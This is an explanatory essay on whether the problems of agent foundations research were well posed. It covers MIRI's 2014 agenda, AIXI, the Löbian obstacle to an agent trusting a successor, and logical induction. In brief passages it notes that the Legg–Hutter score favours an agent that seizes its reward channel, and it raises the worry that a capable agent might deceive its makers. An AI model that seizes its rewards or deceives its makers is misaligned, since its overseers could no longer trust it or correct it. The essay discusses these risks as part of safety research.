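# Whether the problems of agent foundations were well posed enough for research to progress

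## What agent foundations research set out to do, and what makes a problem well posed

Agent foundations is research toward a mathematical theory of reasoning and choice for agents that are part of their own environment. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts to bring something about, such as a person, an animal or software. The research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff expected people to build machines smarter than humans one day, and wanted to understand beforehand what would make such a machine reliably pursue the goals its makers gave it.

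Critics complain that the problems came with no theorem to prove and no test to pass, so nobody, including the researchers, could tell whether the work was making progress. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent a year working on AI safety at OpenAI, made this complaint in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023). He argued that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, because either one lets researchers find out when they are wrong. Quantum computing theorists worked for decades with hardly any experiments, but they had an exact definition of a quantum computer. Deep learning researchers have almost no theory, but they can try things and see what works. In Aaronson's view, research on aligning AI with human aims had neither for decades, and MIRI's part of it looked to him like a priori reasoning close to theology, a word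 he did not mean as an insult.

Aaronson's remedy, in *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), was to work on existing systems. He wrote that research on them is one of the only ways to learn from the world which safety ideas have promise. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that feedback from reality is hard to get on these questions and that people have a terrible record of solving problems without it. But he doubted that an image generator's failures could show anyone how to align a capable agent that might be deceiving its makers.

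Aaronson was talking about alignment research as a whole, and half of his criticism fits agent foundations poorly, because people in that field do prove theorems. They have sometimes learned from a theorem that they were wrong, which is the kind of correction Aaronson asks for. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive way to assign starting probabilities to mathematical statements, and in the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computation can even approximate it. But a proof can only show that a conclusion follows from a definition, not that the definition was the right one. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations full time, concedes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects they should study.

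### The 2014 agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's first research agenda. It selected problems that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. It also required the problems to be tractable, meaning "concrete" and open to immediate progress. The agenda's defenders and critics therefore disagree about whether the problems were tractable, as the paper claimed at the outset.

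"Embedded Agency", by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, recast much the same problems around the idea of an agent inside its world. The full text appeared on the forum LessWrong on 15 November 2018. Since then the work has spread to small groups, while MIRI has turned to public communication. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index (2026) includes posts from Altair's group Dovetail, Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory programme and AIXI Labs (announced in July 2026), along with notices of meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026.

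Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to explain their aim, which was to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that follows every possible continuation to its end and works backward to the best move. No machine can search all of those continuations, but Shannon's description let programmers say what a practical chess program was approximating.

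Shannon started with the rules of chess, including an exact definition of checkmate. Nobody had an equally exact definition of success for an agent acting in the real world. Soares and Fallenstein asked what measure would capture how well such an agent performs, and left the question open. Aaronson ran into the same problem when colleagues at OpenAI hoped he could adapt a theorem from 1990. The theorem shows that a weak checker can verify the claims of an all-powerful, untrustworthy prover by asking it clever questions. An alien could use it to convince us that White has a forced win in chess. Aaronson told Filan that he never got past the analogy, because the theorem depends entirely on "White has a forced win" being a mathematical statement, which "the AI loves humanity" is not.

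### The idealised agent and what it leaves out

The programme had a model of a good answer in Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on induction. A predictor receives a string of bits one at a time and has to guess the next. It considers every program that might be producing the string. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves its weight, and the predictor drops a program as soon as its output disagrees with the bits received. The prediction combines the outputs of the remaining programs by weight. A string x has the weight M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x, and the predicted chance that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x).

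A theorem shows that when a computable process produces the bits, the predictor's expected squared errors have a finite sum over an unlimited future, and that sum is at most a constant times the length of the shortest program that describes the process. Soares and Fallenstein observe that Solomonoff had settled which worlds count as possible (the computable ones), how to weight them (simpler ones get more weight) and how to score a reasoner (by its predictions).

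Hutter extended the problem in 2000 from predicting to acting. On each turn, his agent, AIXI, outputs an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It keeps the same kind of weighted collection of programs, but these programs also take its actions as input. AIXI calculates the total reward each possible plan would earn on average across the programs, then takes the first step of the best plan. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a score for any agent. The score of an agent π is Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), where the sum runs over computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. AIXI is the agent with the highest score. Soares and Fallenstein called this measure the type of formalisation they were looking for, which answers part of the complaint that they had no idea what success would look like.

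No computer can run AIXI, but that was a lesser worry, since an ideal can guide people who only approximate it. The trouble lies in what the ideal assumes:

- AIXI stands outside its world and touches it only through its inputs and outputs. Nothing that happens in the world can damage or rewrite it. For an agent that the world itself computes, the possible worlds shrink to those that contain the agent, and Soares and Fallenstein could not say which worlds those are or what it means for one of them to be simple.
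- It holds a complete model of every candidate world, whereas a real agent is smaller than the world it has to model. AIXI does not even fit into its own picture: it considers only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable.
- It knows what every program will output. Soares and Fallenstein contrast it with someone who faces a box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A real reasoner may know exactly which contraption is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out.
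- The Legg–Hutter score counts rewards received. An agent that seizes control of its reward channel therefore scores at least as well as one that does what the rewards were meant to encourage.

An embedded agent is one for which these assumptions fail. In an update on MIRI's research, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that such agents have no clear boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and risk having parts that work against each other.

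The 2014 agenda sorted the difficulties into four topics, together called highly reliable agent design. Realistic world-models covers the learning problem that an embedded agent faces, and how the agent could find the things it cares about (diamonds, say) in a world model written in quite different terms. Decision theory covers what makes an action the best one available. This is puzzling for a deterministic agent because it takes exactly one action, so comparing that action with the alternatives requires an account of what would have happened if it had taken them. An agent has logical uncertainty when it has not worked out what follows from what it already knows, as in the example of the ball and the contraption. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself well enough to decide whether to build it, even though one cannot predict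 its actions.

Under these headings Soares and Fallenstein set eight boxes labelled "Technical problem". Each contains one or more questions, and none contains a conjecture. Some are close to mathematics already. In one, the question is how a limited reasoner could approximate an existing definition, a probability distribution over complete theories of logic. Others call for a "satisfactory" way to formalise logical counterfactuals, or a "satisfactory" set of prior probabilities over logical sentences, without giving a criterion for "satisfactory". On the priors, Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that it was "not yet clear which properties are desirable", or which were possible. A mathematician who took up that problem in 2014 would first have had to decide what counted as a solution.

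### Deconfusion

MIRI's researchers replied that finding the right statement of a problem is itself a result. Soares calls such work deconfusion, meaning that it lets people think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old wonders how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were not much less confused. Georg Cantor and others later developed concepts that make such questions answerable, and any student can now learn them.

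The example is a good one, but it describes a success in hindsight, after researchers had proved the theorems. Someone in the middle of such work has less evidence to judge it by. Soares acknowledged this in 2018 about MIRI's newer, software-based research, where observers had to judge the supposed gain in understanding "mostly via abstract arguments", with few demonstrations to support them.

Some insiders also doubt that "confused" is the right word. Cole Wyeth (2026), in *We are confused about agency*, puts about 65% probability on the word simply being a wrong description of the state of knowledge, since statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for talking about agents. Wyeth thinks particular confusions remain, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it, and that researchers would do better to name those. One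 commenter replied that the problem is the dominant theory, expected utility maximisation, whose anomalies point to a better theory that nobody has found yet. If the commenter is right, a narrow problem may be stated exactly in today's terms and still not address the theory's flaws.

### What "well posed" can mean

The term "well posed" comes from the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who was studying the equations of physics in the early twentieth century. He called a problem well posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Predicting how heat will spread along a metal rod is well posed, but working out yesterday's temperatures from today's is not, because tiny measurement errors produce enormous errors in the answer. Hadamard's conditions apply to problems whose equations are already written down, whereas in agent foundations how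 to state the problem formally was usually still in dispute. His first condition, that a solution exists, still applies there, and Sawin and Demski proved that no computable solution could satisfy a particular list of desired properties.

People usually use "well posed" loosely when they describe a research problem. They may mean that it has a formal statement, as the question of whether P equals NP does. They may mean that everyone would recognise success, even without a formal statement. At OpenAI, Aaronson worked on a watermark for machine-written text, and one can check whether a watermark works. He told Filan that each week the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would praise his progress and then ask for the complexity-theoretic definition of goodness, on which Aaronson had no progress to report. People may also mean that the formal statement captures what they wanted to know.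 A problem can have any of these properties without the others. People are most likely to overlook the absence of the third, because a precise statement feels like progress even when it doesn't capture the original question. From here on, "well posed" means having all three properties.

A well-posed problem can still be hard. P versus NP has had an exact statement for half a century and nobody has settled it, so slow progress alone doesn't show that a problem is badly posed. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an essay marked as unfinished, makes the related complaint that although one might infer from the lack of progress that the question is ill posed, nobody has produced a principled refutation, and people simply fail and give up.

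It helps, then, to go problem by problem and ask:

1. Was there a formal statement before there was an answer?
2. Was there an agreed test of success?
3. Did the formal statement capture the informal question?
4. What remained open after the proof?

### Computability as a test case

The theory of computation is the field's favorite precedent for its questions. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. The logic was formally defined, but "mechanical procedure" was not. Mathematicians didn't need a definition as long as they expected such a procedure to exist, since they would recognize one when they saw it. To prove that none existed, someone had to define what counts as a procedure, so that a proof could rule out all of them.

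Alan Turing did this in 1936 by considering what a person does when calculating on paper. The person uses a finite set of symbols, has a finite number of possible states of mind, and looks at a small part of the page at a time. Turing reduced this to a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. He then proved that no such machine can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, and derived from this that Hilbert and Ackermann's procedure does not exist.

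So half of the formal statement existed beforehand, along with a test for one of the two possible answers. No theorem can establish that Turing's machines capture the informal idea of a procedure, but the case for it is strong. Alonzo Church had reached the same negative result that year from a definition that looked entirely different, and the two definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. In ninety years, nobody has produced a procedure that people accept as mechanical and that a Turing machine cannot carry out. The question of which computations are feasible in practice stayed open and became its own subject decades later.

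Altair draws a direct parallel with Turing, who sought the nature of computation and did not need experiments to find it. A critic replying to the post objected that computation may be an exceptional case of an intuitive notion with a neat formal core, and that using it as the model for agency assumes, without showing, that agency has such a core too. Aaronson, despite his scepticism, offers a second precedent. A mathematician of the 1700s would have thought it hopeless to define "proof", but logicians had done it by the early twentieth century. He is less sure that "explanation" can be defined, because a pebble falls due to the curvature of spacetime, or because it was near the Earth, or because someone let go of it, and which of these is the explanation depends on who is asking.

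Altair's version of the history leaves out that Hilbert and Ackermann had already asked a question that could be settled only with a definition of computation. Turing's definition was therefore useful as soon as he wrote it down, and other people could see that it answered the question. Researchers in agent foundations mostly had to supply both the question and the definition themselves. The closest thing to an outside constraint in the 2014 agenda was a result from logic that applied to the problem of trusting a successor. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, stood in the way of the most natural solution, in which an agent trusts its successor because the two of them reason alike.

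## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to replace itself with a faster agent that follows the same rule. The successor will do only what it can prove safe, so to approve it, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. It can't prove this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent is one that can approve a successor built like itself, so that the design repeats across generations like tiles across a floor.

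### A program that must not overwrite a file

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file, here called the ledger. The current program, A, does its ordinary work without touching the ledger. It installs a new version only if someone supplies a proof that the version is safe, meaning that neither it nor anything it later installs will ever overwrite the ledger. The proof must be in a formal system T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

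Someone now offers A a version B, which runs twice as fast and has the same rule for installing updates. A needs a proof in T that B is safe. Most of it is routine:

1. B's ordinary code never writes to the ledger. A can establish this by inspecting the code.
2. B installs a further version C only after checking a proof in T that C is safe. This is also plain from the code.
3. So if B installs C, then T proves that C is safe.
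4. So C is safe.

Step 4 follows from step 3 only if T also proves "if T proves that C is safe, then C is safe". A needs this for every possible C, because it doesn't know which updates people will offer B. The general form of the missing premise is □X → X, where □X stands for "T proves X". A has to derive this premise inside T, whereas people who rely on T accept it without much thought, since they wouldn't use T if they expected it to prove falsehoods.

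A simple way around this is for A to require that every update leave the installation rule and the proof checker unchanged, and to ask for a proof only about the rest of the code. As Fallenstein and Kumar point out, the designers would then have to establish only once that the checker is sound. However, A could never accept a better checker or installation rule.

### Why no consistent system can supply the premise

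Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □X → X for some statement X, where □X means that T proves X, then T proves X. T can be any system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □X → X, and add "not X" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that X is false, so it also proves that T does not prove X. It can also prove that if T does not prove X, adding "not X" to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not X" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves X.

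Now let W be a program whose only instruction is to overwrite the ledger. If T proved the premise for every program, it would prove "if T proves that W is safe, then W is safe", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that W is safe. T also proves that W is not safe, so T would be inconsistent.

A cleverer argument for B would not help either. Any proof that B is safe would have to show that B will never install W, and so that T never proves W safe. An inconsistent T would prove everything, including that W is safe, so T would be proving its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. A therefore has to turn down B, and it would have to turn down an exact copy of itself for the same reason.

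*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same obstacle for an agent that compares expected utilities. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component can suggest another action, but it must prove the action is at least as good as the default. This is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the rewrite is an improvement.

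A Gödel machine also can't prove that any particular rewrite is better than its default, which is to carry on as a Gödel machine. It can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. If the system is inconsistent, it could prove anything, so a machine that carries on might happen to approve the best possible action.

### The button that never gets pressed

Writing the missing premise into T as an axiom about T itself would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this is more than a quirk of formal proof, and illustrate it with what Yudkowsky had called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed,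 so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

The argument requires only that the agent trust its later self's reasoning. An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button immediately, because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from trusting its later self that much. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that a good solution must let an agent approve safe rewrites without letting it put a task off forever.

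An agent that uses probabilities does not automatically meet this condition. In 2013 Paul Christiano, then a graduate student working with MIRI, tried with colleagues to avoid Löb's theorem by having the agent assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. Fallenstein found that an agent built on their system procrastinates in almost the same way.

### Counting down, and ways to avoid it

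The simplest repair, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed, gives each generation a different system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and form Tₙ₊₁ by adding "if Tₙ proves X, then X" to Tₙ for every X. Then Tₙ₊₁ proves that Tₙ is trustworthy, though it can't prove this about itself. If A checks proofs in T₇, it can approve a B that checks proofs in T₆, and so on for seven replacements. Each program checks proofs in a weaker system than the program that built it, and the one that checks proofs in T₀ can't use this argument to approve a successor.

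One reviewer of MIRI's work suggested that a designer could start the agent's supply of self-trust at a million instead of seven. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that MIRI didn't have such agents ready to run and wasn't "just unwilling to pick a big number". He thought a finite supply of self-trust didn't address the underlying problem.

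In a 2013 technical report, Benya Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of systems that prove only true statements, in which each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is trustworthy about a certain class of statements. The agent now moves up the sequence with each rewrite, so it can keep rewriting itself without running out of systems. The trust covers only statements that a checkable condition holds for every number, such as "The ledger is intact at step k, for every k." "Someone presses the button at some step" does not have this form, so the agent can't use this trust to justify putting off pressing the button.

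Fallenstein and Soares showed how to put comparisons of expected utility in the same form when the agent discounts the future. The agent adds up the new action's utility until some cut-off time and assumes the best possible results after that. It then proves that, for every cut-off, this total is at least as large as the utility the default action has accumulated by any point in time.

Another of Fallenstein's ideas, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. The system includes a symbol κ for some whole number and has no axiom that fixes its value. An agent approves an action once it has proved that nothing bad will happen for κ steps. When the successor proves this about its own actions, the agent may conclude only that nothing bad will happen for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. The agent's own step brings the total to κ. The agent can't prove any upper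 limit on κ, so it won't approve a plan that is safe for only a million steps.

Commenters on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong post from May 2014, discussed the worry that this chain is also finite, because some descendant will discover that κ has run out. One answered that these agents never discover anything about κ and can always build another agent like themselves. This improves on the countdown, but the agent can prove safety only for a period whose length it doesn't know, not forever.

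### Reflection in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism, a relative of this idea, in HOL4. HOL4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and its formal language is higher-order logic, or HOL. Ramana Kumar, then at Cambridge, and collaborators had already described HOL inside HOL4. They were therefore working with two copies of the logic, an outer one in which people work and an inner one that the outer one describes. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted a theorem of the form "if the inner logic proves X, then X" for any suitable X that a user supplies.

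Gödel's theorem implies that the outer logic needs an extra assumption for this. They assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size too large to build from smaller sizes by the usual operations of set theory. A collection of that size can serve as a universe in which everything the inner logic proves is true. Their software, about 1,800 lines of code with 1,000 lines of supporting proofs, proves that X means the same in that universe as it does outside.

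This would seem to bring the countdown back, because the outer logic always has to assume one more of these cardinals than the inner logic does. Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with that by leaving the number as a variable. In terms of the ledger, let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any versions it permits, leaves the ledger alone through t updates. Before installing v, program A demands a proof of this statement:

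*For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).*

If such a proof exists, A may conclude the slightly weaker statement that Safe(t, v) holds if there are t + 1 nested cardinals. Trusting v therefore requires one more cardinal. But for A to be safe through t + 1 updates, v has to be safe through only t, because installing v uses up one update. The extra cardinal matches the extra update, so A can meet the standard that it sets for v, and v can set the same standard for its own successors.

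This approach still assumes that there are t nested cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the assumption holds in a model built from a still larger infinity, called a Mahlo cardinal, whose existence set theorists often assume. A proof that a file on a disk is safe therefore depends on infinite sets that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove to exist.

The theorem works for almost any condition substituted for Safe. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), an interview with Kumar, explains that researchers can mostly sidestep the question of which actions are safe when working on technical problems like this one. That is fine for the ledger, because everyone knows what overwriting a file means, but somebody would still have to define Safe for an AI system that is supposed to act in people's interests.

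Fallenstein and Kumar left building an actual self-modifying program to future work, and one reviewer noticed that they had no working proof checker for the inner logic either. Kumar later led a follow-up project. Soares reported in 2016 that it was "slow going" because HOL itself needed more development before it could support the work.

### Symptom or ailment

Christiano doubted that any of this was especially important for AI safety. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a post on the website Arbital, he agreed that there were open philosophical questions about reasoning under logical uncertainty. But he expected a human-level reasoner to handle self-improvement correctly as one more decision under that kind of uncertainty. The reviewer of the 2015 paper who cited Christiano said more directly that the obstacle probably doesn't arise for agents that use probabilities and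 judge their own reliability by the sort of evidence people use. People trust their own reasoning to a fair extent without a proof, because it has mostly worked before.

Soares agreed with most of this, and said that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He was interested in the obstacle as a symptom. The best available theories of reasoning couldn't handle an agent that reasons about itself, and logic was the best tool for making that failure precise. He wrote that such symptoms were often easy to treat one at a time, but that MIRI wanted "insight into the underlying ailment". He also thought switching to heuristics settled less than the reviewers supposed, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable ideal probably won't work well either.

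The procrastinating probabilistic system from 2013 is some evidence for Soares, since it had a version of the problem without relying on proofs. It is only one system, though, and human beings are good evidence for Christiano. Soares's reply does show that people at MIRI would not have counted every way round Löb's theorem as success. The countdown from a large number gets round the theorem for as many generations as anyone could want, but Soares rejected it because it didn't address the underlying problem. He offered no test that researchers could use to determine whether another solution did.

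Fallenstein and Soares came closer to a test in 2014 by asking for an agent that approves obviously safe rewrites and still presses the button. Fallenstein's endless sequence does well by that standard, at least for goals like protecting the ledger. But they called it a partial solution and wrote that a "fully satisfying" one was still an open problem. Unlike most of the problems on the 2014 agenda, this obstacle had an exact statement before anyone tried to remove it. Researchers could say precisely why a proposal failed but had no equally precise test for success.

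### Tiling since 2018

In 2018 Nate Soares announced that he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on something else. In a footnote he promised a paper soon, "Or, at least, eventually." The paper does not seem to have appeared. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index lists two posts from the summer of 2018 by another author, one called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites no such paper by Soares and says that Löb's theorem had created serious obstacles for work on logical agents. As long as the solution is unpublished, nobody outside MIRI can check it or learn what Soares took the problem to require.

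Abram Demski left MIRI in 2024 and continued to work on tiling with few resources. That November, in *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski invited people to join an unfunded project for ten hours a week through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. *Understanding Trust*, published in March 2025, starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and tries to derive a positive result from the absence of that obstacle.

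Demski and colleagues changed the definition of trust so that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. It assumes that the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and earns the same reward, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines. Demski and colleagues call the result unsatisfying because an agent that makes every decision in a single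 calculation never has to trust a later one.

Demski and colleagues wanted a theorem that allows for Vingean reflection, where the agent can't predict its successor's actions, and their third theorem mostly does. The agent knows the rule it will later use to choose, but not which action it will choose. The theorem requires strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one entry in the policy and may not trigger another self-modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up on a personal website, proposes to drop this last assumption by settling for bounded optimality or by requiring the agent to explore its environment.

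*(AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. It also examines what happens once a certified system can modify itself. Results of this kind rule out a checker that gives the right answer about every system. But an agent choosing its own successor doesn't need such a checker, because it can consider only designs it is able to verify.

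The theorems of 2025 also address a different formal question from the one that Löb's theorem blocks. Program A had to prove that B would protect the ledger. An agent in *Understanding Trust* needs only to expect that changing its later self would not raise its utility, though that expectation could be wrong. This reading of "trust" suits someone who asks when a rational agent would leave its later self unchanged, but someone who wants a guarantee about the ledger must still establish that the agent's expectations are accurate. Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as sketches and name reasoning under limited computation as the main thing missing. They propose to build the next version on logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them.

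## Logical induction and probabilities for unproved mathematics

Logical induction, which Demski and colleagues hope to build on, is a method for answering questions such as how likely the 10^100th decimal digit of π is to be a 7. Computers have calculated only a few hundred trillion digits (about 10^14), so nobody can look this one up. Most people would say one in ten, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer because the definition of π fixes the digit.

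If the digit is in fact a 7, then arithmetic proves the claim (φ), so φ follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as it would from any other statement. Probability theory requires that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B, so Pr(φ) must be at least Pr(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning gives "not φ" probability 1 and φ probability 0. In both cases, assigning φ a probability of 10% breaks the rules of probability theory. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the method, reports that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

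The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability, made by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that if your probabilities break them, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses you money however things turn out. When the bets are about the digits of π, the bookmaker only has to know a digit that you don't, so by this standard anyone who hasn't worked out all of mathematics is irrational.

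Thinking for longer should change the probability someone assigns to an unproved mathematical claim, but not the probability they assign to a die roll. In slides for a talk on the paper, Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues compare a ten-sided die with the tenth digit of √10. The probability that the die shows a 7 is 10% after a minute's thought and still 10% after a day's. For the probability that the digit is a 7, they suggest 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0% in the end.

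An obvious repair is to enforce Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed a method of this kind in 1967, and Paul Christiano proposed another in 2014. This weaker rule allows an answer of 10%, but it also allows 90%.

### Which properties to ask for

Two years after the 2014 agenda, Garrabrant and colleagues still found it "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers had responded by listing properties that a good reasoner ought to have and working out which ones a reasoner can have at the same time. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen, several from statisticians and philosophers who wrote decades before MIRI existed. For example, a program should be able to compute the probabilities, and they should become consistent if the reasoner thinks forever. About 30% of the claims that the reasoner assigns a probability of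 30% should turn out true.

One natural item on the list, proposed by Haim Gaifman in 1964, conflicts with the others. It says that a reasoner's confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as it checks more and more cases and finds that they all hold. No computable method can do this and also become consistent in the limit. Sawin and Demski's 2013 theorem rules out such a method even under a much weaker consistency requirement, provided the reasoner keeps an open mind about claims that nobody has proved or refuted.

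Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a similar conflict in the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam wanted probabilities for every sentence of a language rich enough to express scientific theories, and he wanted a machine to be able to work with them. In a standard framework, every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define those probabilities, then "has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no such formula can do. Mercier and colleagues then tie certainty to provability instead of truth. A formula can define some of the resulting probability assignments, but no program can compute any of them. Anyone who wants a computable method therefore has to give up at least one of the desiderata, and listing the desiderata doesn't determine which.

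MIRI's researchers posted two papers in April 2016, each addressing part of the problem. One, *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), dealt with logical relations between claims. Earlier work had required only consistency in the limit. A program could meet that standard while assigning 100% probability to both "this computation outputs 0" and "this computation outputs 1", as long as it corrected those probabilities after running the computation.

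To do better, they looked at sequences of claims that a program can write out quickly, meaning that the time to reach the nth claim grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Let Mₙ(φ) be the method's probability for φ at stage n. If φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ are three such sequences, and for every n it is provable that exactly one of the three claims is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) must approach 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find by stage n. Another condition requires the probability of a contradiction to approach 0, and the last requires the probabilities to converge whenever each claim in a sequence implies the next. If every φₙ is a theorem and every ψₙ and χₙ is a contradiction, the probabilities of the contradictions approach 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1, even when the method cannot yet prove φₙ at stage n.

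They met these conditions by adapting an algorithm that Demski had published in 2012. It draws programs at random, treats each program's output as a list of claims, and keeps the list unless it contradicts the lists already kept. A claim's probability is the chance that the algorithm keeps it. But nothing in the algorithm makes the probability of a 7 move toward 10%, and Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues conceded that they had no reason to expect that it would.

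The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, was about learning such frequencies when the answers arrive late. Late answers make it hard to recognise a good forecaster. For example, the first claim in a series might be that a certain remote digit of π is even. The next ten claims all repeat that a second digit is even, the next hundred all concern a third, and so on. A forecaster who can't predict the digits should say 50% every time. But if the tenth digit is even, a billion claims in a row are true, and someone who had been guessing "true" looks far better. The solution was to score forecasters only on claims far enough apart that the answer to one arrives before the next forecast.

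*Inductive Coherence* ended with the remark that it was not yet clear how to reconcile its framework with methods that learn frequencies. A good reasoner would need to assign consistent probabilities to related claims, as the framework did, and the right probability to a claim that looks random, as the frequency methods did.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

The criterion that Garrabrant and colleagues published that September treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Giving φ a probability of 10% on some day means offering to buy or sell shares in φ that day for 10 cents each. The definition has four ingredients:

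- A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pₙ(φ) is the price of a share in φ on day n, and lies between 0 and 1.
- A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of claims, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, that settles more claims as the days pass. Dₙ might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that issues orders each day, such as "buy three shares in φ and sell two in ψ". The size of an order can depend on prices up to and including that day's, but it has to vary continuously with them. An efficient trader writes its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
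- A world labels every claim true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true.

If a trader buys x shares in φ on day i, the purchase is worth x(W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)) in the world W, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true there and 0 if it is false. For a sale, x is negative. Let W(Tᵢ) be the total for all of the trader's orders on day i. The trader exploits the market if the set of all the numbers

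W(T₁) + W(T₂) + … + W(Tₙ), for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is a limit to what the trader could lose and no limit to what it could gain. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars by then. From that day on, every share it buys is sure to be worth a dollar, so it gains 50 cents a day forever.

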